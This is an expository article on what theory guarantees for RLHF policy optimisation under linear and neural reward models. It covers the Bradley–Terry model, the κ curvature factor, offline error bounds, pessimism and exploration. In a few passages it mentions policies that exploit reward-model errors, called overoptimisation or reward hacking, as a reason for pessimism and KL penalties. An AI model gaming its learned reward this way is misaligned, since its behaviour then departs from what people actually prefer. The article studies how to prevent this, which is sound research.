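# Linear and Neural Function Approximation in Policy Optimisation from Preferences: What the Theory Guarantees

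## What is being learned from comparisons, and what does a guarantee promise?

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody can write that reward down. But a person who would struggle to score a summary out of a hundred can usually pick the better of two, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns from such comparisons. ChatGPT is the best-known product of RLHF, and researchers have also applied the method to games and robots.

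Theorems about learning from preferences bound how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one, for a given number of comparisons and under stated assumptions. Many of the sharpest bounds assume that the reward is linear in a fixed list of features. The systems in use are neural networks, and bounds for these need further conditions.

### A reward that nobody observes

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is one run of states and actions. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward h steps ahead multiplied by γ^h, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between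 0 and 1, no policy has a value above 10.

In RLHF the reward exists but the agent never observes it. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which the agent produces two trajectories and a person picks the better one. Each such judgement is a comparison, or query. The agent ends a trajectory with probability 1 − γ after every step, so step h takes place with probability γ^h, and the undiscounted sum of rewards along a trajectory equals the discounted value on average. People can therefore compare undiscounted sums.

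Work on language models mostly uses a simpler setting, the contextual bandit, with the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from the PRISM dataset, in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The user preferred the second answer, and that one binary preference is the only data for this prompt.

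### The Bradley–Terry model

Nearly all of the theory relies on the Bradley–Terry model to infer a reward from such bits. Under this model, the first option wins with probability σ(reward of the first − reward of the second), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Suppose three responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. Then A beats B with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88. When the options are trajectories, each reward in the formula is the sum of the rewards at every step.

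This is a strong assumption, because the first two probabilities determine the third, and a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A is impossible. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) accepts the restriction to simplify the analysis, while *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) presents it as a reason to use game-theoretic methods that have no scalar reward. The basic model also assumes that all annotators share one reward, which Liu and colleagues point out is rarely true of real datasets.

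Adding 100 to all three rewards leaves their differences unchanged, and therefore the probabilities too, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two reward functions. In a contextual bandit, the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. This is usually harmless because the best response to each prompt stays the same. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) removes the ambiguity by convention, requiring the reward parameters to sum to zero.

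With several steps, comparisons leave more of the reward undetermined. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what unlimited comparisons of full trajectories leave undetermined. The comparisons cannot determine rewards on transitions that the agent can never reach. They also cannot detect whether a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) has been added to the reward, where s′ is the next state and Φ is a function of the state that takes the same value at every starting state. Along a trajectory these terms cancel in pairs and leave only a constant. Neither kind of change affects which policies are optimal.

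Adding a constant to every step's reward can change which policy is best when the agent's actions affect how long a task lasts. If a task ends when the agent succeeds and each step gives a reward of −1, the agent should finish quickly. Adding 2 to every step's reward makes it better to delay finishing. But if people compare only segments of equal length, the constant raises both segments' totals equally, so the comparisons don't change. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that this failure can occur. Du and colleagues' formulation avoids it because chance alone decides when a trajectory stops, so a constant per step raises the value of every policy equally.

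Noise in human answers helps. If people always chose the option with the higher reward, comparisons would reveal the order of the options but not the size of the differences in reward, and in a random environment the order is not enough to find the best policy. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people choose the lower-reward option reveals the size of the difference. Skalse and colleagues stress that this benefit depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

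### From comparisons to a policy

The standard way to estimate the reward is maximum likelihood, which picks the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable. If A beat B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the estimated reward gap between them is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. In general, the method maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ(reward of the winner − reward of the loser).

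In the two-stage route, a reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for a policy that scores well under the fitted reward. Language-model developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the model before preference training, because optimising too hard against the reward model can produce a policy that exploits its errors. The one-stage route has no separate reward model. Its best-known method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the policy directly to make the observed choices likely. It needs no new responses during training, whereas the two-stage route must repeatedly sample from the current policy.

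Most theorems bound the suboptimality of the final policy, which is the best policy's value minus the final policy's value. Both values are measured under the true hidden reward, not the fitted one. Du and colleagues state a typical aim, which is for the suboptimality to be at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition of the best policy varies between papers. Zhu and colleagues use the policy with the highest reward, while Song and colleagues include the penalty for leaving the reference policy in the objective.

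When the agent learns while acting, theorists more often bound the regret, the total reward lost over a run of rounds. In comparison problems each round involves two options, and *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) distinguishes two ways of counting the loss. If the best option has reward 2 and the agent proposes options with rewards 1 and 0, the round's average regret is 1.5 and its weak regret, which counts only the better of the pair, is 1. A regret bound also yields a suboptimality bound. If the regret over T rounds grows like √T, a round picked at random falls short of the best option by roughly 1/√T on average.

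Sample complexity is the number of interactions with the environment that the agent needs for a given accuracy, and query complexity is the number of human comparisons it needs. Human judgements are harder to obtain than interactions in a simulator. Du and colleagues tried to explain why, in early experiments, human feedback on fewer than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough. In bandit papers the two counts are the same because every sample is a comparison, so *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) uses "sample complexity" for the number of queries.

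### Linear and neural function classes

Estimating a separate reward for each response is feasible only when there are few possible responses. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can produce about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, and almost none of them will ever appear in a comparison. The learner has to generalise, so the analyst uses function approximation, which means restricting the reward to a family of functions with a manageable number of parameters.

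Both families below start from a feature map φ, a known function that turns a state and action into a vector of d numbers. The formulas come from Du and colleagues.

| Object | Formula | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ | d |
| Log-linear policy | π(s, a) = exp(φ(s, a)·w) / Σ_a′ exp(φ(s, a′)·w) | d |
| Two-layer ReLU network | f(s, a) = (1/√m) Σ_ℓ b_ℓ max(0, φ(s, a)·w_ℓ) | m × d |

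The network has m hidden units, indexed by ℓ, and m is called its width. Each is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs zero until its weighted input turns positive. The outer weights b_ℓ keep their random starting values, and training changes only the inner weights w_ℓ. Du and colleagues use networks of this shape for the reward, for the policy (inside an exponential, as in the log-linear case) and for the value function that guides the policy's updates.

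A neural network can represent rewards that a linear model with the same features cannot. For example, if the only features are a response's length x, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a constant 1, a linear reward can only rise with length over the whole range, fall over the whole range, or stay flat. A network with two hidden units can represent a preference for medium-length responses, because max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) rises until x = ½ and then falls. A linear model could do the same only with an added feature such as x².

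A linear reward can still draw on a neural network, which can supply the features φ. A common choice for φ is the last hidden layer of a language model, which according to Liu and colleagues has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. Maximum likelihood then reduces to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, a well-understood problem in which every local optimum is global. This requires φ to stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues freeze it to simplify their analysis, but acknowledge that reward training could also change φ in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model.

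### Four ways to go wrong

Most guarantees begin with realizability, the assumption that the true function belongs to the class being fitted. In the linear case, this means that some parameter vector μ* reproduces the hidden reward exactly. In the neural case, Du and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted average over infinitely many random hidden units, with bounded weights and with each unit switched on or off according to its random initial weights. A network of finite width m only approximates such a function, so an error remains even when the assumption holds.

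*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates three errors that arise in fitting any such model. Let L(f) be the expected loss of a function f and L̂(f) its average loss on the sample. In this problem, the loss is the negative log-likelihood.

- Approximation error is the gap between the lowest L in the class and the lowest L that any function could achieve.
- Statistical error is the largest difference between L and L̂ over the class. It comes from having finitely many comparisons.
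- Optimisation error is the amount by which the training algorithm misses the lowest L̂ in the class.

The three errors add up to a bound on the excess loss. The trained function's L exceeds its L̂ by at most the statistical error, and its L̂ exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most the optimisation error. That best function's L̂ in turn exceeds its L by at most the statistical error. The trained function's excess loss is therefore at most approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimisation error. Enlarging the class reduces the approximation error and usually raises the statistical error. Linear and neural models differ most in the optimisation error. Standard algorithms can make it as small as desired for a linear reward, while many analyses of deep networks assume it is zero. Theorems that make this assumption apply to an ideal minimiser of the loss, which training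 may not find.

All of this measures error on the distribution that produced the data, but a learned policy may produce a different distribution of responses. Coverage describes how well the data represent what a good policy would do. Song and colleagues measure it by dividing each response's probability under a policy by its probability in the data, then taking the largest ratio. If a good policy gives some answer 30% of the time and the data contain it once in a thousand, the ratio for that answer is 300. No useful bound on the ratio can hold for every language policy, because at least one of the 10^470 responses has a probability of 10^−470 or less in the data, and a policy that always gives that response has a ratio of at least 10^470. Useful theorems therefore limit the policies they consider, or measure coverage in the d-dimensional feature space.

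Poor coverage multiplies the other errors. Jiao and colleagues give a bound for fitted Q-iteration, a method that learns values by repeated regression on observed rewards. Apart from a term that vanishes with more iterations, the policy's expected shortfall is at most 2γC/(1 − γ)² times the square root of the combined approximation, statistical and optimisation error. C is a coverage factor, equal to 1 at best. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 180C, and the maximum value is 10 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A combined error of 0.0001 then gives a bound of 1.8 when C = 1 and 10.8 when C = 6. The second bound guarantees nothing, because the shortfall cannot exceed 10.

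### The curvature factor κ

Learning from comparisons multiplies the error by a factor that does not arise with numerical rewards. The analyst estimates win probabilities from the data and then converts them into reward gaps. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that the error in the reward is roughly the error in the probability divided by the slope of the sigmoid. The sigmoid is nearly flat when one option is much better than the other, so a small error in the probability can then become a large error in the reward.

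The curvature factor κ is the largest value of one over that slope across all possible reward gaps. The slope at a gap z is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so its inverse is e^z + 2 + e^(−z), which equals 4 at z = 0. If rewards lie between −5 and 5, the gap can reach 10, and κ is e^10 + 2 + e^(−10), or about 22,028.

At a gap of 10, the worse option wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and at a gap of 9, about once in 8,100. In a thousand comparisons it will most likely never win at either gap, so that much data can hardly distinguish the two. The same number of comparisons easily distinguishes a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, where the expected wins are 500 and 731. Long trajectories make the problem worse because their rewards add up, which allows larger gaps. With rewards between 0 and 1, κ is about 5 for single steps but 22,000 for trajectories of ten steps.

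Since κ is a worst case over all pairs, its effect depends on which pairs people compare. Kayal and colleagues observe that the inverse slope stays close to 4 for two nearly equal options, and they design their algorithm to gradually restrict its queries to such pairs.

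## How accurately can a linear reward be learned from a fixed set of comparisons?

In the offline setting, people have made n comparisons and will make no more. If the reward is linear in d known features, maximum likelihood recovers it with an error of order κ√(d/n), but only in the directions of feature space that the comparisons covered. A policy that relies on the estimate in other directions can perform badly however large n is. Zhu and colleagues proved both results and a guarantee for a more cautious policy.

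### Logistic regression on feature differences

In comparison i, a person sees a prompt and two responses. Let xᵢ be the first response's feature vector minus the second's, and let yᵢ be 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. With a linear reward the gap between the two is xᵢ·μ*, so the first response wins with probability σ(xᵢ·μ*). Maximum likelihood, here a logistic regression on the xᵢ, minimises the average loss

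L̂(μ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(xᵢ·μ) + (1 − yᵢ) log σ(−xᵢ·μ)],

and the matrix of second derivatives of this loss is

H(μ) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(xᵢ·μ) xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid. The curvature in a direction v is the average of σ′(xᵢ·μ)(xᵢ·v)², which is never negative, so the loss is convex. The answers yᵢ do not appear in H. Apart from the slope, the curvature depends only on which pairs people compared.

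The error Δ = μ̂ − μ* between the estimate μ̂ and the true parameter μ* can be measured in the norm ‖v‖_S = √(vᵀSv), where S = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences xᵢ. Then ‖Δ‖_S is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward gap over the pairs in the data.

### Deriving the error bound

We scale the features so that every feature vector has length at most 1, and assume that μ* has length at most B. We also restrict the estimate to length at most B. Reward gaps then lie between −2B and 2B, and κ = e^(2B) + 2 + e^(−2B). In the proof, the compared pairs are fixed and only the answers are random.

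1. The estimate minimises the loss, so L̂(μ̂) ≤ L̂(μ*).
2. The slope of the sigmoid is at least 1/κ, so the curvature in every direction is at least 1/κ times that of S. With g for the gradient of the loss at μ*, Taylor's theorem gives L̂(μ̂) ≥ L̂(μ*) + g·Δ + ‖Δ‖²_S/(2κ).
3. Together these give ‖Δ‖²_S/(2κ) ≤ −g·Δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the right side is at most ‖g‖_S⁻¹ ‖Δ‖_S, where the first norm uses the inverse of S. Hence ‖Δ‖_S ≤ 2κ‖g‖_S⁻¹.
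4. The gradient at the truth is pure noise: g = −(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − σ(xᵢ·μ*)) xᵢ. Each bracket has mean zero and variance at most ¼. The n noise terms affect g only through the d-dimensional space that the features span, so ‖g‖²_S⁻¹ is at most d/(4n) on average.

The mean of ‖Δ‖²_S is therefore at most κ²d/n. Zhu and colleagues use a concentration inequality in step 4 to get a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

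‖Δ‖_S ≤ C κ √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a universal constant. The parameters that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around μ̂, narrow in directions that people compared often and long in the others. The printed lemma has B in the exponents of κ where its proof has 2B. The proof is right, because two vectors of length 1 can differ by a vector of length 2. For B = 5 the difference is between 150 and 22,028.

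If some direction never appears in the data, S has no inverse, so we use S + λI instead, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Since μ̂ and μ* both have length at most B, this adds at most 4λB² to the squared error, and the bound becomes C√(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²).

Linearity matters most in step 2, and steps 1 and 3 do not use it. With a nonlinear reward, H has an extra term, the noise in each answer times the second derivative of the reward, which can make the curvature negative. Linearity also keeps xᵢ the same for every μ, so one matrix S works throughout the proof. Step 4 needs realizability, because the noise has mean zero only if the true reward is exactly linear in these features. After the proof, linearity lets us convert an error in μ into an error in reward, which is φ·Δ for any response.

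With the 768 features of GPT-2 small and B = 1, κ is about 9.5, and guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 0.1 under this bound requires κ²d/0.01, or about 7 million, comparisons. With B = 5, it requires 37 trillion. The bound is loose, though. By the classical large-sample theory that Zhu and colleagues also use, the squared error eventually falls to at most κd/n, which reduces the first figure to about 730,000. Several later algorithms try to remove κ altogether.

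Because the ellipsoid limits the error in all directions at once, the guarantee still holds for a policy chosen after looking at the data. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) relies on this when it fits two reward functions to two sets of labels on the same pairs. The two labels for a pair may depend on each other in any way, provided each set follows its own Bradley–Terry model. It is harder to relax the assumption that comparisons are independent of one another. Liu and colleagues point out that real preference data are often collected adaptively, so confidence statements have to allow for dependence.

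### A direction that people rarely compare

Suppose each answer has two features, its accuracy and its number of jokes, with true weights 1 and −0.5. In 990 of 1,000 comparisons, one answer is more accurate by one unit and both have the same number of jokes. In the other 10, one answer has an extra joke and both are equally accurate. The more accurate answer wins 723 times, about as often as expected. The answer with the extra joke would be expected to win about 4 times in 10, but it wins 6. The probability of it winning at least 6 times is 13%.

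Maximum likelihood gives weights of ln(723/267) ≈ 1.00 and ln(6/4) ≈ 0.41. This is an excellent estimate by the theorem's measure. S has diagonal entries 0.99 and 0.01, so ‖Δ‖_S is only 0.09. If the learner knows that both weights lie between −1 and 1, then κ ≈ 5.1 and κ√(d/n) ≈ 0.23.

Suppose the policy must choose between a plain answer and an equally accurate one with three jokes. Their estimated rewards are 1.00 and 2.21, but their true rewards are 1 and −0.5. The greedy policy picks the answer with the highest estimated reward, so it chooses the one with three jokes.

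The error in the predicted reward gap between two responses whose features differ by z is at most ‖Δ‖_S ‖z‖_S⁻¹. For three extra jokes, ‖z‖_S⁻¹ is 3/√0.01 = 30, and an error of 0.09 on the data becomes 2.7 on the policy's choice. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the same problem for a simple bandit, where a poor option with very few samples can look best by chance even when there is plenty of data on a good option. Choosing the option with the highest estimated reward worsens the problem because it favours options whose rewards are overestimated. Zhu and colleagues connect this to overoptimisation in practice, where the true reward first rises and then falls as the policy is trained to maximise a learned reward.

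### The greedy policy can fail at any sample size

In the joke example, more data of the same kind would eventually correct the mistake. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with one prompt, four actions and true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9) in which more data never does.

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

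People compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons, and a₂ with a₃ once. That single comparison is the only evidence about the first weight, and the worse action, a₂, wins it with probability σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. If a₂ wins and the other comparisons turn out roughly as expected, the estimated first weight is positive and the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂, at a loss of at least 1. The expected suboptimality is therefore at least 0.1 for every n > 1. The example depends on a₂ and a₃ being compared only once as n grows. If that pair made up a fixed share of the data, the greedy policy would eventually pick a₃.

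### Pessimism

The cautious alternative is to judge each policy by the worst reward function in the ellipsoid and choose the policy whose worst case is best. For a linear reward the worst case has a formula. If φ̄ is the average feature vector of a policy's responses over the prompts, its pessimistic value is

(φ̄ − v)·μ̂ − (radius of the ellipsoid) × ‖φ̄ − v‖_S⁻¹,

with S + λI in place of S where necessary. The vector v is a reference point, explained below. In the joke example, with v = 0 and a radius of 0.23, the penalty reverses the choice.

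| Answer | True reward | Estimate | ‖φ̄‖_S⁻¹ | Pessimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Three jokes | −0.5 | 2.21 | 30.0 | −4.6 |

Any radius above 0.04 would do, and an ellipsoid that contains the truth needs at least 0.09.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the suboptimality of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times

√(κ²(d + log(1/δ))/n + λB²) × ‖φ̄* − v‖_(S+λI)⁻¹,

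where φ̄* is the average feature vector of the best policy. The proof splits the suboptimality into three parts. The first is the best policy's true value minus its pessimistic value, the second is the best policy's pessimistic value minus the chosen policy's, and the third is the chosen policy's pessimistic value minus its true value. The second part cannot be positive, because the algorithm chose the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Nor can the third, as long as the ellipsoid contains the truth, because a worst case is never better than the truth. Only the first part remains, and it is at most twice the radius times the norm above.

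So the data need to cover only what the best policy does, a condition known as single-policy coverage. The third part can still be large for the greedy policy, which may choose actions that the data hardly cover. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the greedy policy's regret with a coefficient that depends on how well the data cover every action that some reward function in the class would rank first. The paper notes that pessimism replaces this coefficient with the smaller single-policy one but is harder to implement.

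In the four-action example, nobody compares the best action, a₄, with any other. But its feature vector is exactly the difference between those of a₁ and a₂, which people compared n − 1 times, so its coverage norm is close to 1. Action a₃ has a pessimistic value of exactly 0, so whenever the ellipsoid contains the true parameter, the pessimistic policy avoids a₁ and a₂ and loses at most 0.1. Zhu and colleagues simulated this example with n from 10 to 500, running 100 trials at each size. The error ‖Δ‖_S shrank as predicted, the greedy policy still performed badly, and the pessimistic policy's suboptimality went to zero. The simulation confirms the theorem on an example built to illustrate it, but does not measure how often such cases arise in practice.

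The reference vector v is included because comparisons reveal only differences in reward between actions. Suppose the only two actions have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so the penalty for both actions grows without limit as λ approaches 0 if v = 0, but stays bounded if v = (1, 0). The recommended choice of v is the most common feature vector in the data.

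The worst case has no such formula for a neural reward model. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy acts as a substitute, because it keeps the policy where there are data. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) follows the theory more closely. To explain how to limit reward hacking, it assumes a linear reward on top of a fixed encoder, builds the same confidence set and optimises the worst case within it.

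### Is the bound the best possible?

This rate is the best possible in its dependence on n, d and coverage. Zhu and colleagues show that, for some feature map, no method can guarantee a suboptimality below a constant times Λ√(d/n) across all problems in which the best policy's coverage norm is at most Λ. The result holds when d > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and n is at least a constant times dΛ².

The construction uses d/3 prompts with three actions each. For each prompt, either the first or the second action is best, by a margin Δ₀, and only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first action. A learner needs about 1/Δ₀² informative comparisons per prompt to tell which action is best. If Δ₀ is of order Λ√(d/n), there are too few such comparisons, and any method picks the wrong action for a constant fraction of the prompts. The rewards in this construction have a small range, so κ stays bounded. The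 lower bound therefore does not show that the factor κ in the upper bound is necessary.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a newer lower bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, that applies to every purely offline method, including direct preference optimisation. Faster rates are possible on easier problems. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (2024) studies the same linear model with finitely many states and actions, and obtains exponential convergence in identifying the best action for each state. The two results are compatible because the hard problems in the lower bound have margins that shrink as n grows. When the margin is fixed, a small enough error in the reward doesn't change which action is chosen.

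### Greedy policies under a penalty

Zhu and colleagues' failure result applies to a policy that only maximises reward. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that pessimism is unnecessary when the objective includes the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy. Their objective is the expected reward minus 1/η times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. Whatever the reward function, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor between e^(−η) and e^η. The probabilities that any two candidate policies give a response therefore differ by at most a factor of e^(2η), so data that cover the best policy also cover whichever one the learner picks.

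With the penalty, the maximum-likelihood fit needs about 1/ε comparisons to reach a suboptimality of ε, against 1/ε² without it, under the same single-policy coverage. For ε = 0.01, that is 100 comparisons instead of 10,000, ignoring constants. The constants matter when the penalty is weak, because e^η rises from 2.7 at η = 1 to 22,026 at η = 10. Wu and colleagues also measure suboptimality against the best penalised policy, which is an easier target. In the four-action example, even that policy would still choose a₁ with at least e^(−η) times the probability that the reference policy gives it.

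### Rankings, trajectories and nonlinear rewards

InstructGPT's annotators ranked several responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to such rankings by assuming that the person picks the top response with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, then picks the next in the same way from those that remain. OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treated these as separate comparisons. Zhu and colleagues show that both this method and maximum likelihood on the full ranking converge, and that the full-ranking method has smaller variance for large n. In simulations with three random features, the full-ranking method had smaller error for K = 4, and its advantage was greater for K = 9. Their finite-sample bound for the full-ranking method has an extra factor of K², which they attribute to a loose analysis.

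When people compare trajectories of H steps, xᵢ becomes the difference between two sums of features, and the same proof works. But κ grows like e^(2HB), and the pessimistic policy requires known transition probabilities. If people instead judge single actions by their long-run value under optimal play, the error bound still holds, but how to apply pessimism is an open problem, because the ellipsoid bounds the value of the best policy and the algorithm would need a lower bound for every policy.

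For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward's first derivatives with respect to its parameters are at most α₁ in size and its second derivatives at most α₂. The squared error bound then gains a term (κα₂ + α₁α₂B)B², which comes from the extra curvature term in step 2 and does not shrink as n grows. With κ = 10, B = 1, α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0.01, the bound on the error itself never falls below about 0.33 times the constant C. This floor may be an artefact of the proof, because the true parameters still minimise the loss when data are unlimited. Zhu and colleagues left open whether a bound for nonlinear rewards can shrink to zero, and later work on deep reward models partly answers this. ReLU networks do not satisfy the assumption on derivatives, because their first derivatives jump where a unit switches on.

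### When prompts are the scarce resource

All of these bounds treat policy optimisation as an exact calculation once the reward is known. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) instead studies how well a policy trained on n prompts does on new ones. It assumes that the true reward of every response is available, so n counts training prompts, not comparisons. The reward is linear, the objective includes the KL penalty, and the policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(φ·w).

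Their main quantity is a matrix V, the covariance of the features under the policy's own responses, averaged over the training prompts. The gradient of the training objective is V(μ* − w). If V is positive definite, the gradient is zero only at w = μ*, and training recovers the true parameters exactly because the rewards contain no noise. The theorem that guarantees this requires more than a trillion prompts when d = 768 and both the features and the true parameter vector have length at most 1. The number is so large because the eigenvalues of V then sum to at most 1, which makes the smallest at most 1/d.

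Li and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition called feature coverage. Every feature vector, for any prompt and response, must lie within a distance εₙ of the space that V spans, with εₙ shrinking at least as fast as 1/n. They also assume that the responses to a prompt have linearly independent features, which allows at most d responses per prompt, far fewer than a language model can produce.

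The proof uses algorithmic stability, which means that a method generalises if replacing one training example barely changes its output. Under feature coverage, replacing one of the n training prompts changes the objective on any prompt by order n^(−1/2), and the suboptimality is of order n^(−1/2) up to logarithms. Gradient ascent achieves the same rate after n² steps and stochastic gradient ascent after n⁴, which for 1,000 prompts is a million and a trillion steps respectively. Simulations with 7 to 22 prompts and at most 38 dimensions followed the predicted rate.

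The bound is called dimension-free, but its constant grows with the inverse of the smallest positive eigenvalue of V. If V spans k directions, that inverse is at least k, so the bound is at least of order √(k/n), much like the √(d/n) for comparisons. Rare directions weaken this bound too. If only one prompt in n supplies some direction, the smallest positive eigenvalue is at most 1/n, and the bound stops shrinking as n grows.

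Li and colleagues warn that their bounds, which assume a linear reward, may not account for risks from complex, nonlinear human preferences. They add that anyone who applies the bounds in a safety-critical setting without allowing for misspecification could underestimate alignment errors.

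## How does policy optimisation with exploration work when everything is linear?

A pessimistic learner avoids feature directions that the comparisons missed, but an agent that can still act and request comparisons can explore them. PG-RLHF, the algorithm that Du and colleagues propose for linear rewards, does this by adding human feedback to PC-PG, an earlier exploring algorithm that observes true rewards. With enough data, the only error left in its guarantee comes from features that cannot fully represent long-run values. But the number of samples the guarantee requires grows as ε^(−18), and much of that growth comes from a loose step in the proof.

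### Why the agent keeps its old policies

Policy gradient methods improve a policy in small steps, using data that the policy itself generates. If the policy never reaches a reward, the data do not show how to improve it. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) tested this in *PC-PG* on a "combination lock". The agent's first action takes it into one of two chains of H steps. At each step, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end, and the correct one carries a penalty of 1/H. One chain ends in a reward of 5 and the other in a reward of 2.

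PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, solved the lock in all 20 runs at H = 2 and in none at H = 5, 10 or 15. With an added bonus for novel states, it succeeded in 40% to 55% of runs at the longer lengths. It failed when the policy reached the end of one chain, became almost deterministic and never went back to try the other. PC-PG succeeded in every run. It keeps every policy it has produced and trains from states that any of them can reach.

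### One phase of PG-RLHF

PG-RLHF runs for N phases, each with five steps.

1. The agent updates its mixture of past policies. Let ρₙ be the average of the state-action distributions of all policies so far. To draw from ρₙ, the agent runs a randomly chosen past policy from the start state and stops with probability 1 − γ after each step. It also takes K samples from the newest policy, estimates the average of φφᵀ, and adds this to a running sum Σₙ that starts from the identity matrix.
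2. A person makes M_HF comparisons. For the first trajectory in each pair, the agent picks a past phase at random, starts from a state and action in that phase's mixture and follows the policy that the phase produced. The second trajectory comes from a fixed baseline policy, run from the start state.
3. Maximum likelihood fits the reward parameter μ̂ to this phase's comparisons, as in the offline setting. Comparisons from earlier phases play no part.
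4. The algorithm gives a bonus b(s, a) of 1/(1 − γ), the largest value any policy could have, to every state and action with φᵀΣₙ⁻¹φ ≥ β. All others get no bonus.
5. The policy takes T natural policy gradient steps on the fitted reward plus the bonus.

The quantity φᵀΣₙ⁻¹φ is large for features that past policies rarely produced. With one-hot features, which give each state-action pair its own coordinate, the quantity equals 1/(1 + f), where f is the pair's visit frequency summed over phases. If β = 0.1, a pair keeps its bonus until f exceeds 9.

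Each natural policy gradient step begins with a regression. The agent draws a state and action from ρₙ and follows the current policy from there, which gives one noisy sample of the long-run value Q under the fitted reward plus bonus. Stochastic gradient descent on M_SGD such samples produces a vector θ for which φ·θ approximates Q − b. The policy's parameters then change from w to w + ηθ. Because a log-linear policy is proportional to exp(φ·w), this multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηφ·θ), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If two actions have fitted values of 9 and 3 and η = 0.1, the odds of choosing the better one over the other rise by a factor of e^0.6, about 1.8. In states where some action still has a bonus, the policy chooses at random among the actions that have one.

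The policy from each phase is a uniform mixture of that phase's T iterates, and the final output is a uniform mixture over phases. PC-PG can instead return its best policy because it observes rewards. PG-RLHF otherwise takes its mixture, bonus and policy update from PC-PG, and adds the comparisons and the reward fit.

### The baseline condition

The theorem assumes that the reward is exactly linear in φ. It also needs a condition on the baseline policy. Let x be the summed features of a trajectory that starts from any state and action and follows any policy, and let y be those of a baseline trajectory. For some constant c_base between 0 and 1, every direction v must satisfy

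E[((x − y)·v)²] ≥ c_base E[(y·v)²].

Comparisons give information only about differences between trajectories, and this condition ensures that those differences vary in every direction the baseline uses. A baseline that always produces the same features fails the condition, because comparing two of its trajectories gives x − y = 0.

As stated, the condition excludes many simple problems, though Du and colleagues defend it as a technical one. Suppose the features are one-hot, the agent never revisits the start state, and v is 1 for each action in the start state and 0 elsewhere. Then x·v = 1 for every trajectory from the start state and for every baseline trajectory, so the left side is 0, the right side is c_base, and the condition fails. Du and colleagues' own test environment is of this kind. The failure is probably harmless, because the proof uses the condition only on average over the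 sampled trajectories, and with γ = 0.9, nine in ten of those start in a different state.

### Transfer error

The remaining assumption bounds the error of a linear fit to Q − b, where Q is the value function under the true reward. The linear function that fits best on the mixture ρₙ must have a mean squared error of at most ε_bias, the transfer error, on states that the optimal policy visits, with actions chosen uniformly at random.

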